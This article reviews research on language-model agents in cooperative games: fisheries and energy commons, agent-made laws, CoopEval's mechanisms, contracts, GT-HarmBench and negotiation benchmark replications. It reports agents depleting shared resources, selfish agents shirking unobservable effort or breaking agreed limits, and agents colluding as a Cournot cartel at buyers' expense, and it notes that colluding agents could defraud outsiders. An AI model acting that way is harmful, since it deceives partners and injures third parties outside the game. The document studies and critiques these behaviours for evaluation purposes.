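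Models from late 2025 and 2026 still differ widely. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a harsher fishery, where an agent drops out permanently if its catch and savings together fall below 7 tons in a round. Five agents need 35 tons a round, well under the 50 that a full lake can supply. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive through all 12 rounds in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 collapsed the fishery in every run, after fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived because the others caught too little.

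Across all eight models, the lake and at least one agent lasted to the end in 72.5% of runs. GPT-4o's figure was 53.3%, but it also includes the pasture and the river, where models did worse than at fishing. There has probably been progress, but the two figures can't be used to measure how much.

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that replenishes itself. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others took, and were told to maintain their own supply. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum replenishment rate, but drained it when demand was higher. In the scarcest condition, the average reserve fell below the level at which it replenishes fastest within five to seven rounds.

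These agents also hurt themselves, because a depleted reserve meant less electricity for them later. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would sustain the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models behaved more like users who care much less about the future. Some of this behavior may be a reasonable response to uncertainty about what the others would leave, since the models could not see one another's withdrawals.

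### Laws that the agents write themselves

GovSim agents can complain about overfishing but can't stop it. Rehm let them pass laws, written as short computer programs, that the game then enforced. A law could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. A sandbox tested each proposal and showed voters its immediate effects, and a majority had to approve it.

The table gives the share of 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. In the scarce version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can feed only four agents.

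| Rules | Lake can feed all five | Lake can feed only four |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 52.5% | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 75.0% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | – | 27.5% |
| Laws by a single dictator | – | 15.0% |
| Majority vote, with 100 tons in a common treasury | – | 27.5% |

The improvement when food was plentiful is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). New skills can't explain most of it, since the same models played with and without laws. Haiku went from no successful runs to four out of five.

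In the scarce version, the agents often drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling someone, then voted them down. Across all versions, only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named a victim passed. To find out why, Rehm had the models vote on fixed ballots. A law that expelled a named agent at once won 8% of votes, while the same law with the expulsion deferred to a future crisis won 55%. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference. The agents had a means of enforcement, but whether they used it depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice.

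Agents had little need to expel anyone when they had a treasury. In ten of the eleven successful runs with one, all five members stayed because the agents passed laws to share the reserve.

### Four ways to make cooperation rational

*CoopEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares several kinds of rules on the same four games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0.

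In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both get the lower price, plus $2 for the seller who named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other by a dollar. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds. In the public goods game, three players can put points into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally, so a player who puts in 1 point gets back only half a point.

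Each of the four mechanisms gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate:

| Mechanism | What changes | Why cooperating can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round | A defector loses the partner's future cooperation |
| Reputation | Partners change every round, but players see each other's record | A defector loses the cooperation of later partners |
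| Mediation | Players may let a mediator choose for them, following a published plan | The mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates |
| Contract | Players may sign binding payments that depend on their actions | Payments make defecting the less profitable move |

Repetition works as it does in the first section's example. With these payoffs, a player expects 10 points from lasting cooperation and 7 from defecting and then facing defection in every later round.

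A contract can also make cooperation the better choice, for example by letting anyone who cooperates collect 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. If only one does, the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

A mediator does not transfer points between players. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows Row's payoff.

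| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too. A player can therefore delegate without the risk of being the only cooperator.

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under each of them, since nobody gains by being the only one to sign, delegate or forgive. The players have to find the better equilibrium, and in the last two mechanisms they also have to write the mediator's plan or contract that supports it. Every agent drafts one, the agents vote on the drafts, and they can then choose whether to play under the winning draft.

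### Which mechanisms worked

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times, so most games were cross-play.

They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show the published payoffs rescaled in the same way.

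| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
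| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts rank first on average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediation are nearly tied, and repetition, which needs no outside enforcer, is close behind. Repetition does much worse with three players. In the public goods game, a player can punish a free rider only by withholding a contribution, which also hurts the third player.

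Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

In *CoopEval*, one good contract draft was usually enough for the whole group, because deciding whether to sign it was easy. Older and smaller models could sign a contract they might not have written themselves. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had more trouble with mediators, because they often failed to delegate even to the winning one.

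### New partners and natural selection

Cooperation dropped from 0.587 under repetition to 0.321 or less under reputation, where partners changed every round. An earlier experiment with people found the opposite tendency. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, even though reputation should let strangers trust one another. Uncertainty about a new partner's intentions was also common.

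Showing players whom a partner had defected against did not help. Scores were slightly lower, though the margins of error overlap. In theory, players need this information, because defecting against a cheat may be a fair punishment. The models may have struggled with the longer histories.

Reputation might work better if players could leave partners with bad reputations. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that RepuNet raised cooperation in public goods games from 0.19 to 0.85 by combining reputations with the freedom to cut ties with defectors. In CoopEval, players had to deal with whomever they met, so they could respond to a bad record only by defecting. But RepuNet changed several things at once, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving.

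The researchers also simulated evolution. They started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more, as if users were switching to the more successful agents. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021. (The method does not work for reputation.)

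This is good evidence that cooperation under these mechanisms does not depend on naive players, since the models that exploit others did not take over. But no model learned during the simulation. Scores rose because weaker players such as GPT-4o became less common. A new model built to exploit the survivors might still do well.

### Does better reasoning make models more selfish?

CoopEval's abstract reports a worrying trend that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. The evidence comes from earlier work. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game in groups of four. Its cooperation fell sharply when the researchers made it reason step by step or reconsider its choice. The model was the same in each case, so the reasoning itself probably caused the drop.

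*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game in which agents could join a group that punished free riders. Ordinary models mostly joined, while most reasoning models stayed out, contributed less, and earned lower payoffs individually and as a group.

In CoopEval's own results, by contrast, all the modern models defected almost every time in one-shot dilemmas without a mechanism, whether they reasoned or not, so the results don't single out reasoning as the cause of defection. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and some of that cooperation came from deliberate randomness, which its output described as a way to remain unpredictable.

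GovSim seems to point the other way, since the stronger models were the ones that preserved the resource. Several differences in design could explain both results:

- **What selfish reasoning recommends.** In a one-shot dilemma, defecting always pays more, so a selfish player who thinks harder should defect. In GovSim, emptying the lake costs the agent most of its own future catch.
- **How hard it is to cooperate.** Contributing to a pot takes no skill. A GovSim agent has to predict how fish stocks will respond to five catches, and weak models often get this wrong.
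- **What "stronger" means.** Piatti and colleagues compared models of different general ability. The public goods experiments compared reasoning with its absence.
- **Talk and instructions.** GovSim agents can agree on a limit every month, and their prompts are meant to be neutral. CoopEval's players can't talk, and their prompts tell them to maximize their own points.

The difference in incentives probably matters most. CoopEval's models defected in single rounds but often cooperated once a mechanism made cooperation profitable, and in both cases they usually cited self-interest in their written reasoning. In Rehm's scarce fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of successful runs from 2.5% to 27.5%, which is also consistent with this explanation.

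Incentives do not explain the results in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, though, where reasoning models lost money by staying outside the group that punished free riders. They also do not explain o3's refusal to share free information. Some reasoning models seem to settle on a suspicious or short-sighted strategy that leaves them worse off. Testing the same models with reasoning on and off, in both a one-shot dilemma and a long game, would help to separate the explanations.

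### Playing against someone like yourself

A selfish player might also cooperate because the partner thinks the same way. If two copies of a program are bound to make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, they get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect, so cooperating looks better. This argument works under evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence of what the partner will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice does not cause the partner's.

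Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this by telling models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%. They also proposed a formula for such reasoning. Suppose both players intend to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. The partner makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise still defects. With CoopEval's payoffs, switching is worth 2b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b, compared with 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when b is above one half. At 70% similarity, switching is worth 1.4 points.

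Six of the nine models followed roughly this pattern. They always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over its partner.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at a similarity of 80%, but not at all at 100%.
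- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Most of the reasoning appealed to the model's own payoff and very little to the good of the group, so several models gave selfish reasons for cooperating without any contract or punishment. But the effect is easy to disturb. Models cooperated less with more than one partner, and some cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference. Three models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise.

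That makes the signal risky to rely on. If Gemini were told that it was 100% similar to GPT-5.4 mini, it would cooperate, GPT-5.4 mini would defect, and Gemini would get nothing. Models also judge similarity poorly. When Kundu and colleagues let models read a partner's reasoning and rate the similarity themselves, the models consistently rated the partner as very similar. This made cooperation more reliable in the experiment, but a dishonest partner could exploit it.

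### Contracts and concern for others

Contracts did well in CoopEval partly because a contract could depend on everything that affected the payoffs. Huang and colleagues, whose proof about incomplete contracts came up with the grid-world games, argue that real agreements always leave gaps, and that only agents who care about others will fill them. They describe such an agent as maximizing

own payoff + λ × joint reward

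where λ measures its concern for the group. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the joint reward is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 4λ and defecting 3 + 3λ. Against a defector, the values are 3λ and 1 + 2λ. Either way, cooperating is at least as good once λ reaches 1.

The researchers created a gap by adding a choice between high and low effort that could not be observed under any contract. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, under three kinds of instruction. The table shows how close the players came to the best joint outcome (100%) in this version of the prisoner's dilemma.

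| Instruction | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No added instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents usually kept to the part of the contract that code could enforce and put in less effort where it couldn't. In the ordinary version, without hidden effort, adding concern for the group to an enforced contract made little difference, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the argument that concern for others matters most where contracts have gaps.

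The last row mainly shows that the models can follow instructions, since telling them to maximize the group's total makes this a common-payoff game. The middle row is more interesting because the models had no instructions to be selfish or generous, yet they almost always reached the best outcome after agreeing on a contract they had been told nobody would enforce. The condition without a contract also had no discussion, so discussion may explain much of the difference.

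Huang and colleagues then added contracts to a version of GovSim. Across all contract conditions, fully prosocial groups survived about four months longer than fully selfish ones. When fish stocks grew at a fixed rate, unenforced contracts raised the group's total catch, but enforced contracts lowered it. This is the reverse of the ranking in CT-Bench. The agents had written far too cautious catch limits, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient. Even under enforcement, selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds.

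The researchers also estimated λ from how the models played the ordinary games without contracts or added instructions. It was close to zero for four of the five models. GPT-4o's estimate was at least 4, but its choices were also the most random in the same analysis, and CoopEval found that it randomized on purpose, so the estimate may overstate how caring it is.

Agents that care about the group can be exploited, and Huang and colleagues warn that one selfish member can be enough to empty the lake. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code for signs that they care about the group before working together. Such a check would have to be hard to fake, since some models readily cooperated on the basis of a random similarity score.

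## What the games have in common and where they differ

In each game below, at least two players can gain by working together. The games differ in what makes cooperation hard, whom the agents play with, and whose points the researchers count.

| Game | Conflict of interest | Communication | Enforcement | Partners | Source of the agents' behavior | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
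| Colored Trails | Partial | Offers and set phrases | Varies by version | People, copies, other programs | Hand-written rules, models of people, reinforcement learning | Own points |
| CT-Bench | Partial | Free text | None, or contracts | Mostly copies | Language models told to be selfish | Both players' points |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | Strong, with a fixed total to share | Private free text | None | People | Imitation of people, plus planning | Own share of territory |
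| Cleanup and Harvest | Social dilemma | None | Fines or contracts in some versions | Training partners | Reinforcement learning, often with altered rewards | The group's total |
| Melting Pot | Varies | None | None | Strangers | Reinforcement learning or hand-written rules | The tested agents' own average |
| Hanabi | None | Hints | Not needed | Copies, strangers, people | Mostly conventions learned in training | The team's points |
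| Overcooked | None | Actions only | Not needed | Copies, people | Reinforcement learning | The team's soups |
| GovSim | Social dilemma | Free text | None, or laws and contracts in later versions | Mostly copies | Language models with neutral instructions | Survival of the resource |
| CoopEval | Social dilemma | Draft contracts and mediators only | Four mechanisms | Mostly other models | Language models told to be selfish | Own points |

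Differences in partners and scoring explain many conflicting rankings. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player that cooperates at random half the time averages 0.5 points against a player that always defects, while the defector averages 2. Against a copy of itself, the random player averages 1.5 points, compared with 1 for a defector facing its own copy. The defector therefore ranks higher if researchers count each player's own points when the two play each other, but the random player ranks higher if they add up the points each type earns when paired with its own copy.

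GPT-4o behaved much like the half-cooperator in CoopEval. Without a mechanism, it had the lowest average score of the six models, while GPT-5.2 had the highest. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead paired each model with a copy of itself and counted how often their two choices produced the best joint outcome. In prisoner's dilemmas, the rate was 79% for GPT-4o, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. The differences in partners and scoring may not fully explain the reversal, because the prompts also differed. CoopEval told models to maximize their own points, while GT-HarmBench asked them for advice about a realistic situation.

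Rankings can change even when the game and the scoring stay the same. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common. After a simulation in which the more successful models became more common, it came second to last. Its early success presumably depended on partners that later became rare.

### Stories and payoff tables

GT-HarmBench is based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries in which several actors' choices affect one another, matched each to one or more of six two-player games, and wrote a story for each match. It then graded the stories for realism and correct structure, and 1,535 passed.

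In one story, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The model reads the minister's side and the rival's side separately and recommends an action for each. The stories rank the outcomes in words, without numbers.

Across all the stories, the 15 models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. They averaged 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. That average is above chance, since players who choose at random both cooperate in a quarter of these games. The models also averaged 47% in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Random players match half the time in this game, so the models did no better than chance, often because each copy of a model chose its own favorite.

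Cobben and colleagues then presented the same 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoff tables, with actions labeled A and B. The results table shows how often both copies cooperated.

| Model | Story | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

Across the 14 models that faced both versions, mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to 3%. People also became more selfish in the Colored Trails experiment when they saw a payoff table instead of a board, though the change was much smaller.

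Adding numbers to the stories had a smaller effect. In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, where two players on a collision course each hope the other will swerve, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points and the share of Nash equilibria rose by 7.7. The GPT-5 models were among those that changed most, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed.

Cobben and colleagues conclude that a formal presentation makes models more selfish, but the stag hunt complicates this. In that game, hunting stag together is both an equilibrium and the best joint outcome, and presenting only the payoffs raised Opus's rate of choosing stag from 70% to 90%. Payoff tables seem to prompt models to calculate their own best move, which is only sometimes to defect.

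In many of the stories, unlike in the tables, cooperating is also the cautious or lawful choice, such as reporting a data breach or explaining a drug's risks to patients. A model's recommendation to do so counts as cooperative even if it is based on the public interest and ignores the other player. Opus's 98% may therefore measure caution as much as cooperation.

Wording also explains why GT-HarmBench and CoopEval reach different conclusions about which mechanisms work. In GT-HarmBench, a "mediator" is a few sentences in which a respected third party recommends the action that leads to a good joint outcome. This raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, but it is close to telling the model the answer. With the "contract", each player reads that the other is legally bound to cooperate, which raised the share by only 3 points. In chicken, each copy of the model read that the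 other would swerve, so both often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. CoopEval's contracts, which bound both players, did better than its mediators.

In games where players only need to make the same choice, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 69% to 52%, about what two players would achieve by flipping coins, so it had probably been relying on whichever option came first.

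### Two replications of a negotiation benchmark

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam re-ran a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its base game, six copies of a model represent parties to a planned sports complex, such as the developer and an environmental group. The parties must agree on five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds, the developer makes a final proposal. The proposal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the developer and one other party with a veto.

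García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether negotiating helped. They gave the developer the usual description of the game and had it propose a deal without hearing from the other players. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 90% of runs when it answered once and in 80% when it could revise its plan over six rounds. Six copies of the model that negotiated with each other also succeeded in 80%. With ten runs per setup, 80% and 90% differ by only one run, but these results don't suggest that negotiating helped.

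The description includes much of what the developer would otherwise need to ask, such as that the environmental group is worried about dolphins and sea lions. The other parties also have no real vote, because the program counts them as accepting any deal that reaches their minimum. García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not measure communication or negotiation. It does measure some skill, since only 77 of the 720 deals were acceptable, so a random proposal would succeed about 11% of the time. They suggest that the skill is working out a compromise from the description.

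*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) found that models ranked differently from one game to the next. The table shows how often each player ended with an acceptable deal.

| Player | Base game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 35% | 15% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
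| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Rule-based program | 63% | 79% | 68% | 83% |

Mistral-Small did better than the other two models in game 2 but never succeeded in game 3. In the rule-based program, the parties don't converse. Each in turn adjusts the deal until it meets that party's minimum. The program did better than GPT-4o mini in every game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote it because they could not reproduce the original study's version, which had reached 37% in the base game.

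The researchers also varied the prompt, testing all 16 combinations of four optional reasoning steps, such as inferring what the others want. Across these prompts, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 80% to 95%. The original study had found that some of the steps helped, and García and colleagues had agreed, but GPT-4o mini did best with none of them.

The effect of a saboteur was not replicated either. In the original study, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 63% when one party tried to prevent a deal. In the replication, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55% to 90%, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed at 85%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues still consider the original claim about greedy and hostile agents confirmed, because greedy parties kept more for themselves and a targeted party did worse. Those results support the claim about individual parties, but not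 the claim that a saboteur hurts the group. A saboteur would have little influence if the developer hardly uses what the others say, as the single-agent result suggests.

Most of the apparent leaks of private information came from formatting errors. When a model failed to mark its public answer correctly, the software showed the model's private notes to everyone.

### When the prompt supplies the strategy

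In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Gemini Pro agents tend to cooperate when their goal covers several rounds and they know the game is not zero-sum. In one of their two games, agents bid for a resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share. If the whole resource is worth 2 points to each of two agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the resource and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9 points.

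The agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximize only the current round's profit settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total over several rounds changed their actions slowly, and their results depended on their random first moves. A third prompt explained that everyone would gain if all the bids fell together, and advised agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents given this prompt approached the best joint result. Yao and colleagues wanted to offer some insight without being heavy-handed, but the prompt contains the whole strategy, so the result mainly shows that the model can carry it out.

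Their other game is a Cournot game, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The payoffs fit two firms with no production costs that face a price of 15 minus total output:

profit = own output × (15 − total output)

At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 units, the price is 5 and each earns 25. The agents started there, but one soon cut its output to 4 and the other followed. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75 units and earning about 28.

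This cooperation depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. When the researchers made one agent raise its output to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back to 2.5. Cooperation weakened in round 9 and ended in the final round, when cooperating could no longer affect later rounds. In games with more than two agents, it also failed when the agents could see only total output, although that is all they need to calculate their profit. The same model could therefore look cooperative or selfish depending on which round the researchers scored and what information they gave it.

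### Who pays when firms cooperate

When the firms cooperate in the Cournot game, the price rises from 5 to 7.5, which leaves their customers worse off. The buyers' gain in the table is the most they would have paid for each unit minus the price they did pay, summed over all units. It equals ½ × total output × (15 − price).

| | Firms compete | Firms cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 10 | 7.5 |
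| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Both firms' profits | 50 | 56.3 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.1 |
| Profits plus buyers' gain | 100 | 84.4 |

The firms gain 6.3 points and the buyers lose 21.9. Some of the buyers' loss goes to the firms as higher payments. The rest benefits nobody, because the firms no longer make units that buyers would have valued above their cost. Firms that agree to restrict output form a cartel, which competition law usually forbids. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call this outcome the social optimum, because they add up only the players' payoffs.

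The bidding game has the same problem. When two agents lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, the division of the resource does not change, but the operator's income falls from 1 point to 0.2, and the bidders keep the other 0.8 points.

Joint reward counts only the players' payoffs, so it doesn't measure how their cooperation affects anyone else. In one GT-HarmBench story, two psychiatrists protect patients by both resisting pressure to rush them into a drug trial, but the patients' benefit is not part of the joint reward. Agents that worked together to defraud someone outside the game would earn a high joint reward, because the victim's loss would not count.

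### What a sound test would report

A single-agent baseline shows how much of a result depends on interaction. Researchers can give one agent the same information and let it decide alone, or run a simple rule-based program. If either does as well as the group, the group's success is not evidence of negotiation. When no single agent could make the whole decision, the baseline can be what players achieve without dealing with each other, such as the average of about 0.5 on CT-Bench.

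A competence check should use the same game as the main test. GT-HarmBench includes 28 stories in which one action is best for each player whatever the other does, and nearly every model chose it almost every time. When models defect in the other stories, it is therefore probably not because they completely fail to understand them. These easy cases do not test planning or bargaining. To test those, researchers can automate one side of an exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did, as long as this does not make the agent's remaining work harder.

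Cross-play matters most for models that do well with copies of themselves. In GT-HarmBench, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome 88% of the time with a copy and 67% with other models, while Grok 4.1 Fast went from 35% to 39%. The gap between them narrowed largely because a joint outcome depends on both players and most partners were less cooperative than Opus. A report should therefore also give each partner's results. Opus was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, which readers could not tell from its own drop. Cobben and colleagues could calculate these figures from the self-play answers because no model knew whom it was facing. In games where players respond to each other, researchers have to run the mixed games, preferably with unfamiliar partners, as Melting Pot does.

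The instructions should vary too. A useful minimum would be to test selfish, neutral and group-minded prompts, presenting the game under each one both as a story and as a payoff table, with the options in random order. Results from prompts that explain how to cooperate should be reported separately. A single cooperation rate is of little use for a model like Opus, whose rate fell from 98% to 0% when the story was removed from the same prisoner's dilemmas.

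To report effects on outsiders, researchers must first decide whom the game affects. For the Cournot game, they only need to add a line for the buyers' gain. For Melting Pot, they would report the background agents' rewards, and for an alliance in Diplomacy, the losses of the players it attacks. The GT-HarmBench stories would need more work, because the designers would have to assign payoffs to the patients, voters or civilians in them.
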